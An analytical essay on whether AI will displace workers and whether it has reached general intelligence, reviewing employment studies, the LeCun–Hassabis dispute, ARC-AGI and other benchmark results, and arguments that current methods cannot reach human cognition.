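Because of comparative advantage, people will still have work to do, but they may not earn a living from it. If an AI can hold an interview with 50 cents' worth of computing, a person who holds one interview an hour can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but people stopped keeping most of them when their work was worth less than their upkeep.

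Restrepo adds that AI would do at least some of every kind of essential work, because any kind left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy.

The ceiling on wages might stay high for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. At those rates, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, far too few to replace billions of workers. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and an AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

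The change would also be smoother if computing power were the main limit on AI, because firms would automate each kind of work gradually. If the main limit were a lack of the right methods, a breakthrough could cut pay across a whole occupation almost at once.

Restrepo's least certain assumption is that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human being. He imagines an AI therapist who knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human one. He may be right about therapy, but he is less likely to be right about priests or football players, because much of what people want from them is that they are human. If people spent a growing share of their income on services like these, wages could keep rising, and Nadella's second argument would hold even if AI took over all cognitive labor.

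### What has happened to jobs so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of several million American workers up to June 2026. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and by about 4% even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

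Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such effect in a national survey of households. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

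Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a shop instead, there is one fewer programmer but no rise in unemployment. The studies also use different data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that household surveys are not precise enough to follow young workers in particular occupations, but they acknowledge that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

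Researchers also disagree about whether AI caused the gap. If it did, employment of young workers should have fallen most at the firms that use AI most. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes two studies that tested this and reached different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily was much the same as elsewhere. Comparing firms is difficult, since those that adopt AI may differ in other ways, and a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to buy AI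 next year.

Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's, because jobs that people can do from home on a computer are often ones that AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for remote work and interest rates. It shrank when they allowed for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT, so they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. However, the gap has kept widening and is concentrated where people use AI to automate work. AI is probably part of the cause, but these studies don't establish how large a part.

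There is also a little evidence of new jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI. This fits Nadella's first premise, but 6% is only about 75 people. The survey also misses some of the harm, because people who were never hired have no lost job to report.

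The fall in junior hiring raises a problem that Nadella did not discuss. Young workers have traditionally done the first level of cognitive labor and learned enough from it to do the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the knowledge people get from formal education while making experience more valuable. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts still needs experienced lawyers to review them, but it has less reason to hire the trainees who would become those lawyers. The shortage of experienced lawyers would appear only years later, and it would matter less if AI could review contracts by then.

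## Is human intelligence general, and can tests show when AI matches it?

New jobs protect workers only if AI learns them more slowly than people do. People have learned every job that exists, so their intelligence is general in the everyday sense. Some researchers deny that human intelligence is general, and those who accept it disagree about how to test for general intelligence in a machine. By late 2026 the best AI systems match or beat ordinary people on some of the best-known tests of general intelligence. Those scores mean less than they would for a person, because people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and AI is much more uneven.

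### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He thinks evolution specialized people for moving around the physical world and dealing with each other, and that they seem general to themselves because they never notice the problems they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. A universal intelligence would be equally good at every possible problem, which no finite system can be. A general one can learn almost anything given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis thinks the brain is general in this sense. He pointed out that people invented chess and built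 airliners even though they evolved to hunt and gather.

LeCun answered by counting the functions that a brain could compute. Recognizing a face, for example, means taking a pattern of signals from the eye and answering yes or no. Two signals, each on or off, can form four patterns, and there are 2^4, or 16, ways to assign a yes or a no to each pattern. With *n* signals there are

2^(2^n)

possible yes-or-no tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so the number of possible visual tasks is 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun then set an upper limit on the number of possible brains. If a brain has 10^14 connections and it takes 32 bits to describe each one, 3.2 × 10^15 bits describe the whole brain, and there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. Even if every possible brain did a different task, together they would cover almost none of the tasks. An optic nerve with only 52 fibers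 would be enough to make the tasks outnumber the brains.

The arithmetic is correct, and it supports LeCun's complaint that "general" is a poor word for "human-level". But nearly all of those tasks are random lists of yes-or-no answers, with no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to learn. By the same count, every computer ever built is also extremely specialized, so the count can't show whether people are more or less specialized than AI.

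Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is about definitions. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some extent, and LeCun accepts that a person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, though usually very inefficiently. They still disagree about how broad human ability is across the problems that matter. If Hassabis is right, a good enough learning machine should eventually learn to do whatever people can. But if LeCun is right, human ability is a particular collection of skills, and a machine could far surpass people at some of them without acquiring the rest.

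Neither view implies a date for AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that both men said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called AI at the time "nowhere near" it.

Two years earlier, in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had described a wider split between many people who build AI and those who study human and animal minds. AI developers often treat intelligence as one quantity that more computing power can raise, while many cognitive scientists see a mixture of general and specialized abilities that evolved in a body and a society. LeCun builds AI, but his view is closer to that of the cognitive scientists. Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" became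 popular among computer scientists who thought their field had grown too narrow, with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, go further, arguing that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing an AI with one individual misses most of it. Hassabis's airliner is a good example, since nobody could build one alone. But AI systems can also work in groups and draw on what people have written. That human intelligence is collective is a reason to test AI in teams and organizations as well as alone, but it doesn't show that AI will fail there.

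### Chollet's definition

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher and a co-founder of ARC Prize, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than by how many tasks a system can do. A developer can give a machine almost any single skill by programming it or by supplying millions of examples, so having the skill is little evidence of intelligence. If two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, Chollet's definition makes the first more intelligent, at least where chess is concerned. By the same definition, AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. LeCun has since taken a similar view. The Decoder quotes him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

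Chollet's ARC puzzles test this with small colored grids. A puzzle in the same style might show a gray box with colored dots inside it:

| Grid | Dots inside the box | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Three red, one blue | The box, filled with red |
| Example 2 | One green, two yellow | The box, filled with yellow |
| Test | Two red, four blue | ? |

The answer is a box filled with blue, because the rule is to use the most common color. The first example also fits the rule "always use red", but the second rules it out. Nobody tells the solver that counting matters, and the next puzzle has a different rule. The solver must also get every cell of the output grid right.

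According to the launch paper of the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a puzzle from the original set takes people about 30 seconds on average and one from ARC-AGI-2 about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a handful of keys and can click on cells, but receives no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. Each level's score is

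(human actions / AI actions)²

so an AI that needs 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Squaring the ratio punishes systems that try everything until something works. There is a cap on the credit for beating the human baseline, and later levels count for more than early ones.

AI went from almost nothing to almost everything on both tests within two years:

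| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score dates from the launch of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz reported all the November scores except the 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and that its users were complaining of faults.

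The ARC-AGI-2 result is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that recent models saw many similar puzzles in training, whether or not their developers intended this. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3, while working on a puzzle, used ARC's own code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had given it the code. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from about 24% for the previous year's winner, and that the winning programs are open-source and run offline. If a competitor can build a system for these puzzles that scores above 90%, a similar score from a general model doesn't prove that the model can learn anything else.

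ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because its hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones. The main dispute about it is whether the adapted setup is fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits Astra's higher score to the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI had complained that its models struggled to learn over time when the official harness discarded their earlier reasoning.

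OpenAI has the stronger argument. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and the adapted setup lets the model do the same without telling it anything about the games. That is very different from the hand-built harnesses that the ARC Prize Foundation warns about. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation's position is also reasonable, because it gives every model the information needed to win, lets it keep notes, and expects a future AGI to manage with that.

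In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games AI could finish. But in the adapted setup, Astra used about 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games is weaker than it sounds, because the foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten members of the public finished it. It based the human baseline on those who completed each level, so Astra kept up with successful players and would presumably compare even better with an average person. But Astra was efficient only in actions. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition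 doesn't specify which resource to count, and Astra would be far less efficient than the testers if that resource were money.

### Ten abilities borrowed from human tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from what psychologists know about people and define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 authors, who disagree about much else, include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, the critic of language models.

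Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as working memory, made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks's team chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of the total score, and adapted human tests to measure them in AI.

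| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
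| Total | 27% | 57% |

A person with GPT-5's mathematical ability and general knowledge would rarely have such a poor memory. The storage tests measure whether a system can retain new information, such as the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read last week, or a balance sheet format that a team agreed on a few days ago. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests, which fits Karpathy's complaint in the same month that agents lacked continual learning.

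The published scores stop at GPT-5, and newer models would certainly do better on some parts of the test. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means inferring a hidden rule from feedback on one's guesses. ARC-AGI-3 requires much the same skill on a larger scale, and Astra did very well on it. But Astra's success shows only that it can learn within a game, not that it would remember the game a month later. A model that earned full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%.

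Whether 90% would mean "nearly AGI" depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that an extreme weakness in one mental ability usually impairs a person badly, and proposes averages that penalize weak spots. One can write such an average of ten scores, each between 0 and 1, as

AGI_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = 0.5, it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which gives GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. This is the same bottleneck argument from economics, applied to a mind. The geometric mean seems too harsh, since GPT-5 was plainly useful without long-term memory. The ordinary average is too generous, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for a lack of long-term memory.

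*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a deeper problem with using human tests, which is that decades of work with people can't show whether the same questions measure the same thing in a machine. A few arithmetic and memory tests reveal a lot about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The gaps in the table suggest that AI abilities aren't related in the same way, so each test reveals less about the abilities it doesn't measure.

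Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation. An AI with no long-term memory might still do most of an accountant's work by using well-kept files, and an AI that scores 100% might still lack the specialized knowledge that some jobs need.

### Is human-level AI already here?

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the question was settled (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

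Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They call LeCun's kind of doubt coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI to be useful. Human general intelligence comes in degrees, and nobody is good at everything. We still call a physicist intelligent if she can't speak Mandarin or read a map. Chen and colleagues argue that if we excuse such gaps in people, we should excuse them in AI, and that it is unfair to demand that a machine be perfect or think in a human way. They also appeal to Alan Turing, whose 1950 test asked whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation. Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they believe that the future Turing envisioned has arrived.

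Some critics reply that this treats a mind and a language model as black boxes and compares only their outputs. Nobody fully understands how brains produce intelligence, whereas engineers built the models and know that they learned by predicting text. A system with a simple training goal could still end up highly capable, so this difference doesn't settle what a model can do, but it does affect what a test result means. When a child solves a riddle, we can usually assume that she hasn't read ten thousand versions of it, but we can't assume that about a language model.

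The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) offers a milder reply, that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The following month, in March 2026, the best models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that some untrained members of the public could finish in minutes. The AI that Chen and colleagues were writing about was nowhere near human level on Chollet's definition, because it was very bad at learning something unfamiliar. It may well have qualified on their own definition, since it could converse, write and solve problems in a great many subjects. Their argument is good evidence that AI had become general in the sense of broad, but it gives an employer little help in deciding whether the AI could learn a new job.

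### Best performance and consistent performance

Most tests count how often a model gets a question right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model gets easy questions right over repeated tries. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Within each family, the details vary but the skill and the difficulty stay the same.

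Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six. It has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But if four of its six answers to the fourth question are drawn at random, the chance that all four are correct is one in three, so the model scores 33% for the family.

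| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once per family | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 99.8% | 41.6% |

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle instead of the one it was given, or overlooked a false premise in the question.

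The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI. The researchers gave each family's original question to four people, who had no calculators or other aids. On the questions that made it into the exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than the leading models achieved. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If each human answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, people would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. They would surely do better than that, since someone who has counted the mugs correctly will usually do so again, but the exam didn't measure how much better.

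AI also fails on these questions more often than in everyday use, because the authors kept only those that at least one model from spring or summer 2026 had failed.

The study's best evidence is that, across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found hardest tended to be the ones models found easiest. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest skills, though people found them easy. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered partly different questions and the authors wrote all the questions to make models fail. Even so, it shows why a high score can mislead. An employer can safely assume that a person who is good at logic can also count boxes on a shelf, but the same assumption about an AI may be wrong.

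### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

People who believe AI is already general complain that sceptics name a test, watch AI pass it and then name another. Chen and colleagues, quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), call hypotheses that are revised after each AI success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The ARC series looks like a good example. Each version was designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, so AI was bound to do badly at first. When AI caught up, the designers released a harder version, and they are now working on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* likewise kept only questions that some model had missed, and a long enough search for failures will find some in people as well as in AI.

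Sceptics can answer that the tests were only ever stand-ins for generality, and that discovering their flaws is a good reason to replace them. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus argues that people who inferred too much from GPT-6 Astra's successes committed the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Astra's results support him, since it got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but scored less than half as well on AutomationBench, which tests office procedures. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured the ability to learn any new task, Astra should have done better on AutomationBench. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the ARC result was impressive, but said that the key question was how robust the ability is, and predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

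The charge is fair against anyone who said that passing a test would prove AGI and later took it back. ARC Prize didn't do that, and its definition of AGI has stayed much the same since 2019 while the tests changed. But it wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. A sceptic who shared that expectation should now think AGI is closer, even if AI hasn't met the definition.

AI models are also passing the tests sooner. It took them from 2019 to 2024 to pass the original ARC puzzles, less than two years to pass ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to pass ARC-AGI-3 in its adapted form. Some of this speedup comes from companies training new models between tests, since a model that failed ARC-AGI-3 in March did not teach itself to pass by September. Within each game, however, Astra learned on its own, and the games were not public.

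In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is fair because the goal stays the same even if the tests change. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that people could still create such tasks in mid-2026. The standard also limits what sceptics may ask for next. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, but most people couldn't pass those, so an AI that failed them might still have reached human level.

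## Is there something in human cognition that current AI methods cannot reach?

The best AI systems still fail at some things that people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. New models may fix these failures one by one, or the failures may share a cause, which is that current methods can't produce some part of human cognition. Nobody has proved that such a part exists. The best candidate is learning on the job, which AI systems do mostly by rereading notes.

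Among people who think current AI methods cannot reach some part of human cognition, a few think that learning from data can never lead to human-level AI. Many more think that AGI needs at least one new idea. Their opponents think it needs only more computing power, data and practice. Arguments that AGI needs a new idea are often good, but they don't show that AGI is impossible.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

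*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, September 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is "intractable". A problem is tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size in bits, *n*, such as *n*². If the work grows as 2^*n*, each extra bit doubles it, and a problem of 300 bits takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

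Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect any number of examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with a behavior. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, A, that fits in the available memory and satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

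Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s is the set of behaviors a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than a fixed power such as 1/*n*².

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviors, 10 of them are human-like, and a situation takes 100 bits to describe. Random guessing would pick a human-like behavior 1% of the time, so with a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to be right only 1.01% of the time. The engineer needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

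The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. The argument then runs as follows:

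1. Suppose the engineer has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the labeled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behavior.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none exists.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the engineer can't have such a method.

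Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They say the same of AI that reproduces only language or only reasoning, because engineers who could build the parts and join them could build the whole.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the mistake in step 2. The strings in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a fast process could generate, including patterns that are nearly impossible to learn. Human behavior is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and English speakers mostly follow English grammar. A learning method could therefore work on data like these and fail on the strings without contradiction. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows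 that the same steps, applied to labels of photographs instead of human behavior, would prove that computers cannot learn to recognize the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Neural networks have done that since 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that a computer cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her co-authors stress that their proof allows only data that a fast process could produce, as human brains presumably do, rather than arbitrary data. He replies that this restriction excludes too little. It still allows the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which are fast to run but practically impossible to learn from examples, and nobody has shown that ordinary behavior contains anything like them.

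The paper describes people as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, which suggests another defense. For example, someone could encrypt a message by hand, and human behavior would then include an unlearnable pattern. But people usually do such things with pen and paper, one step at a time, and the pattern may be much easier to learn if the data include the steps.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claimed proof, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show that learning human behavior is tractable. His later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that such learning is impossible. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If no tractable process could do that, human beings would be an exponentially unlikely accident.

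A correct proof would also matter less for jobs than it seems to, because it would be about imitating people. An accountant's client wants a correct tax return, not the one a typical human would have filed. AI companies also train models by rewarding correct answers, which can produce results no person had reached. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI misses even the low standard in their formula. That is hard to accept for ordinary conversation, because nearly all strings of letters are gibberish and a chatbot that replies in sensible English therefore beats chance by an enormous margin.

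Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behavior no model we can build will capture. The weather is also a complex system, and weather forecasts are useful because they give probabilities. Language models work with probabilities too, as *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) explains, and don't always produce the same next token. An AI can also do a person's job without predicting that person. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. Leaked answers are a problem with many tests, but they can't explain how AI solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

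### Does understanding need a body?

Guerzhoy restates well-known sceptical arguments in precise terms and interprets many of them as claims about learning. In these arguments, a neural network could in principle do what the sceptic has in mind, but it couldn't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. He puts Yann LeCun's argument about the physical world in this group.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument before LeCun did. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with the world mostly through skills that come from having a body and living among others, and that nobody can write those skills down as rules. He was criticizing programs that followed explicit rules, and was largely right about them. Neural networks don't need anyone to write down the rules, so the argument applies to them only if the skills are also missing from their training data.

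LeCun thinks they are missing from text. In February 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He likes to compare a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and whose optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change.

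The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, makes a related argument in a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) argues that an AI can't get common sense from text, because writers leave out what they assume readers already know. Watching video isn't enough either, because an agent has to act to find out what its actions cause. There is some evidence that text leaves out things that matter. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites an experiment on the trolley problem, where people must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People who faced the choice in virtual reality judged it very differently from people who read about it.

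These arguments imply that AI should fail at particular tasks, and some of those predictions are now easy to check. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like that. Evidently text contains more about the physical world than he thought.

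| Work | What the argument predicts | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about everyday physics | Failure, because nobody writes the answers down | Usually succeeds |
| Reading pictures | Weakness | Still weak; the cause of most errors on *Humanity's First Exam* |
| Using unfamiliar software | Failure, because the AI can't predict what its actions will do | 72.6% on a test of computer use; nearly perfect on unfamiliar games |
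| Nursing and repairs | Failure | Robots can do little of it, even in controlled settings |

The predictions have done well for physical work and badly for most work at a computer. An accountant's AI, for example, needs hardly any knowledge of how objects move. Visual work falls in between, since an architect's AI may draw a staircase that leads nowhere.

One reason for the difference is that AI agents can act inside a computer. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message can test and revise its beliefs without a body, which AAAI says a passive learner can't do. Today's models also train on images, and many learn by trial and error in simulated offices and programming tasks. LeCun's complaint about text alone applies less to them than it did to the models of 2022.

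The example of blind people also weakens his comparison with a four-year-old. Someone blind from birth receives none of the 10^14 bytes that come through the optic nerve but still learns to speak, reason and work. This suggests that the quantity of visual data isn't what makes people intelligent, though it doesn't show that a mind needs no senses at all, since touch and hearing supply some of the same knowledge about objects.

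Robots may fail because AI needs a new kind of world model, or only because they have had too little training data. The internet supplied trillions of words for free, but nobody had a similar record of what hands feel and do. If robots become good at nursing once companies have collected enough of that data, existing methods will have been enough. LeCun's case for a new idea will look much stronger if robots stay clumsy despite plenty of data and good hardware.

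Even researchers who stress embodiment rarely claim that human-level AI is impossible. AAAI's chapter on embodiment accepts that a body is not strictly necessary for learning cause and effect. It also finds no built-in obstacle to robots with human-level intelligence.

### Learning from few examples, and learning on the job

People seem to need much less data than AI does. By the age of 13 a child has heard at most about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many. Tania Lombrozo, who studies natural and artificial minds at Princeton, says in APS's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* that people "are still the most efficient learners for many tasks".

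People also keep learning after their education ends, whereas a model's internal settings, called weights, normally stay fixed once a company releases it. In 2025, four well-known figures argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast or in his essays that models were missing something here, but they didn't all mean the same thing.

| Person | What is missing | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | Improving with practice at a particular job | Teaching the saxophone by leaving notes for the next student |
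| Andrej Karpathy | A way to turn the day's experience into lasting memory | What sleep may do for people |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from what happens | A squirrel, which learns without copying anyone |
| Ilya Sutskever | Carrying over what one has learned to new problems | A teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours |

Patel explains why he finds notes inadequate by imagining a series of saxophone students. The first tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. You write down what went wrong, and the next student reads your notes and tries. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. Patel thinks people are valuable at work less for what they know on the first day than for how much they improve over six months.

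In December 2025 he also pointed out that AI companies were paying experts to help train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this would be a waste of money if the models were about to learn on the job as people do. This is good evidence about what the companies had at the time, but weaker evidence about what they could build, because a company might train a model in spreadsheets just to have something to sell that year.

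Karpathy thinks models in some ways remember too much. They can recite a great deal of the internet, and he would like them to have less memorized knowledge and better methods of thinking. He also criticized reinforcement learning as wasteful. A model may write hundreds of lines to solve a problem and then receive a single signal for whether its answer was right. If it was, every line gets the same reward, including any mistakes along the way. A person would go back and work out which steps helped.

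Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made the most radical criticism. He said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He wants a system that learns continually from its own actions, with no separate training stage. His objection applies most strongly to pretraining. Companies now give models goals and let them practice, which is closer to what he wants, but the models still stop learning when training ends.

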